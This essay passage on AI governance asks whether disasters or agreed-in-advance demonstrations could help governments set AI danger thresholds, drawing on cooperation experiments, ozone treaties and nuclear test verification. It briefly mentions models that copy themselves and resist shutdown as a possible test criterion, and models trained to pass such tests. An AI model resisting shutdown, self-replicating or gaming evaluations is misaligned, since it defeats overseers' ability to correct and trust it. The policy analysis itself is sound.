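The Hugging Face attack did not show how capable a system would have to be before people could no longer stop it. If the experiments are a good guide, more incidents of this kind could make governments more worried without making them agree on a limit. A higher death toll would not solve this problem, because governments would mainly learn from it how bad a disaster could be.

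A vague warning may still help a little. Hurlstone and colleagues cite research in which people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. But in such experiments people tend to pledge less than they say the group needs, and then contribute less than they pledged.

The ozone negotiations only partly fit the pattern. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs after scientists had estimated what it would take to close the ozone hole, but they had agreed to the earlier 50% cut without such an estimate. A known threshold was therefore not essential for every limit.

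Unlike the players, states can inspect and punish one another, and they negotiate for years. These differences could make cooperation easier or harder. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar experiment in which players did better when they could communicate how they felt and what they expected, though this did not change the behaviour of those determined to contribute nothing.

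The most serious difference between AI and the chip game is that one country's restraint might not make up for another's recklessness. In the game, a generous player could cover for a selfish one, but a single AI developer could build an uncontrollable system while everyone else held back. The players also gained no military power by letting the others down. And the experimenters told them that the disaster was real, whereas governments disagree about whether a dangerous threshold for AI exists at all.

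Nobody knows whether researchers could locate such a threshold precisely enough. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about dangerous climate change could never fall close to zero. Unlike the climate, an AI system can be tested repeatedly before its release, but a test might miss an ability that appears only in real use.

### Demonstrations instead of disasters

A demonstration could in principle show where the danger begins without hurting anyone. Researchers could choose the conditions, repeat the test and let foreign experts watch. One reader of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggested designing demonstrations early and persuading leaders to agree beforehand to act if one succeeded. The United States and China might agree, for example, that neither would release a model that could copy itself and resist shutdown in a specified test. Both countries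 would then know the threshold for action, even if the real danger began at a different point.

Past laboratory demonstrations have had much less effect than this idea assumes. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that people could dismiss the behaviour they showed as rare, contrived or role-play. It also suggests that AI may never do anything clearly alarming while it is still weak enough to be safe.

Agreeing in advance on which test results count as alarming would deal with some of these problems, since a government could not easily change its mind after seeing the result. But it would also give companies a reason to avoid the test or train their models to pass it, so outside testers would need enough access to prevent that.

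Harmless demonstrations have worked better when the obstacle was verification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect for years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

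The Cold War was ending by then, so better relations probably mattered more than the measurements. But the joint experiment dealt with a specific technical objection, which another nuclear accident would not have done. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar by separately testing the same AI model and comparing their results.
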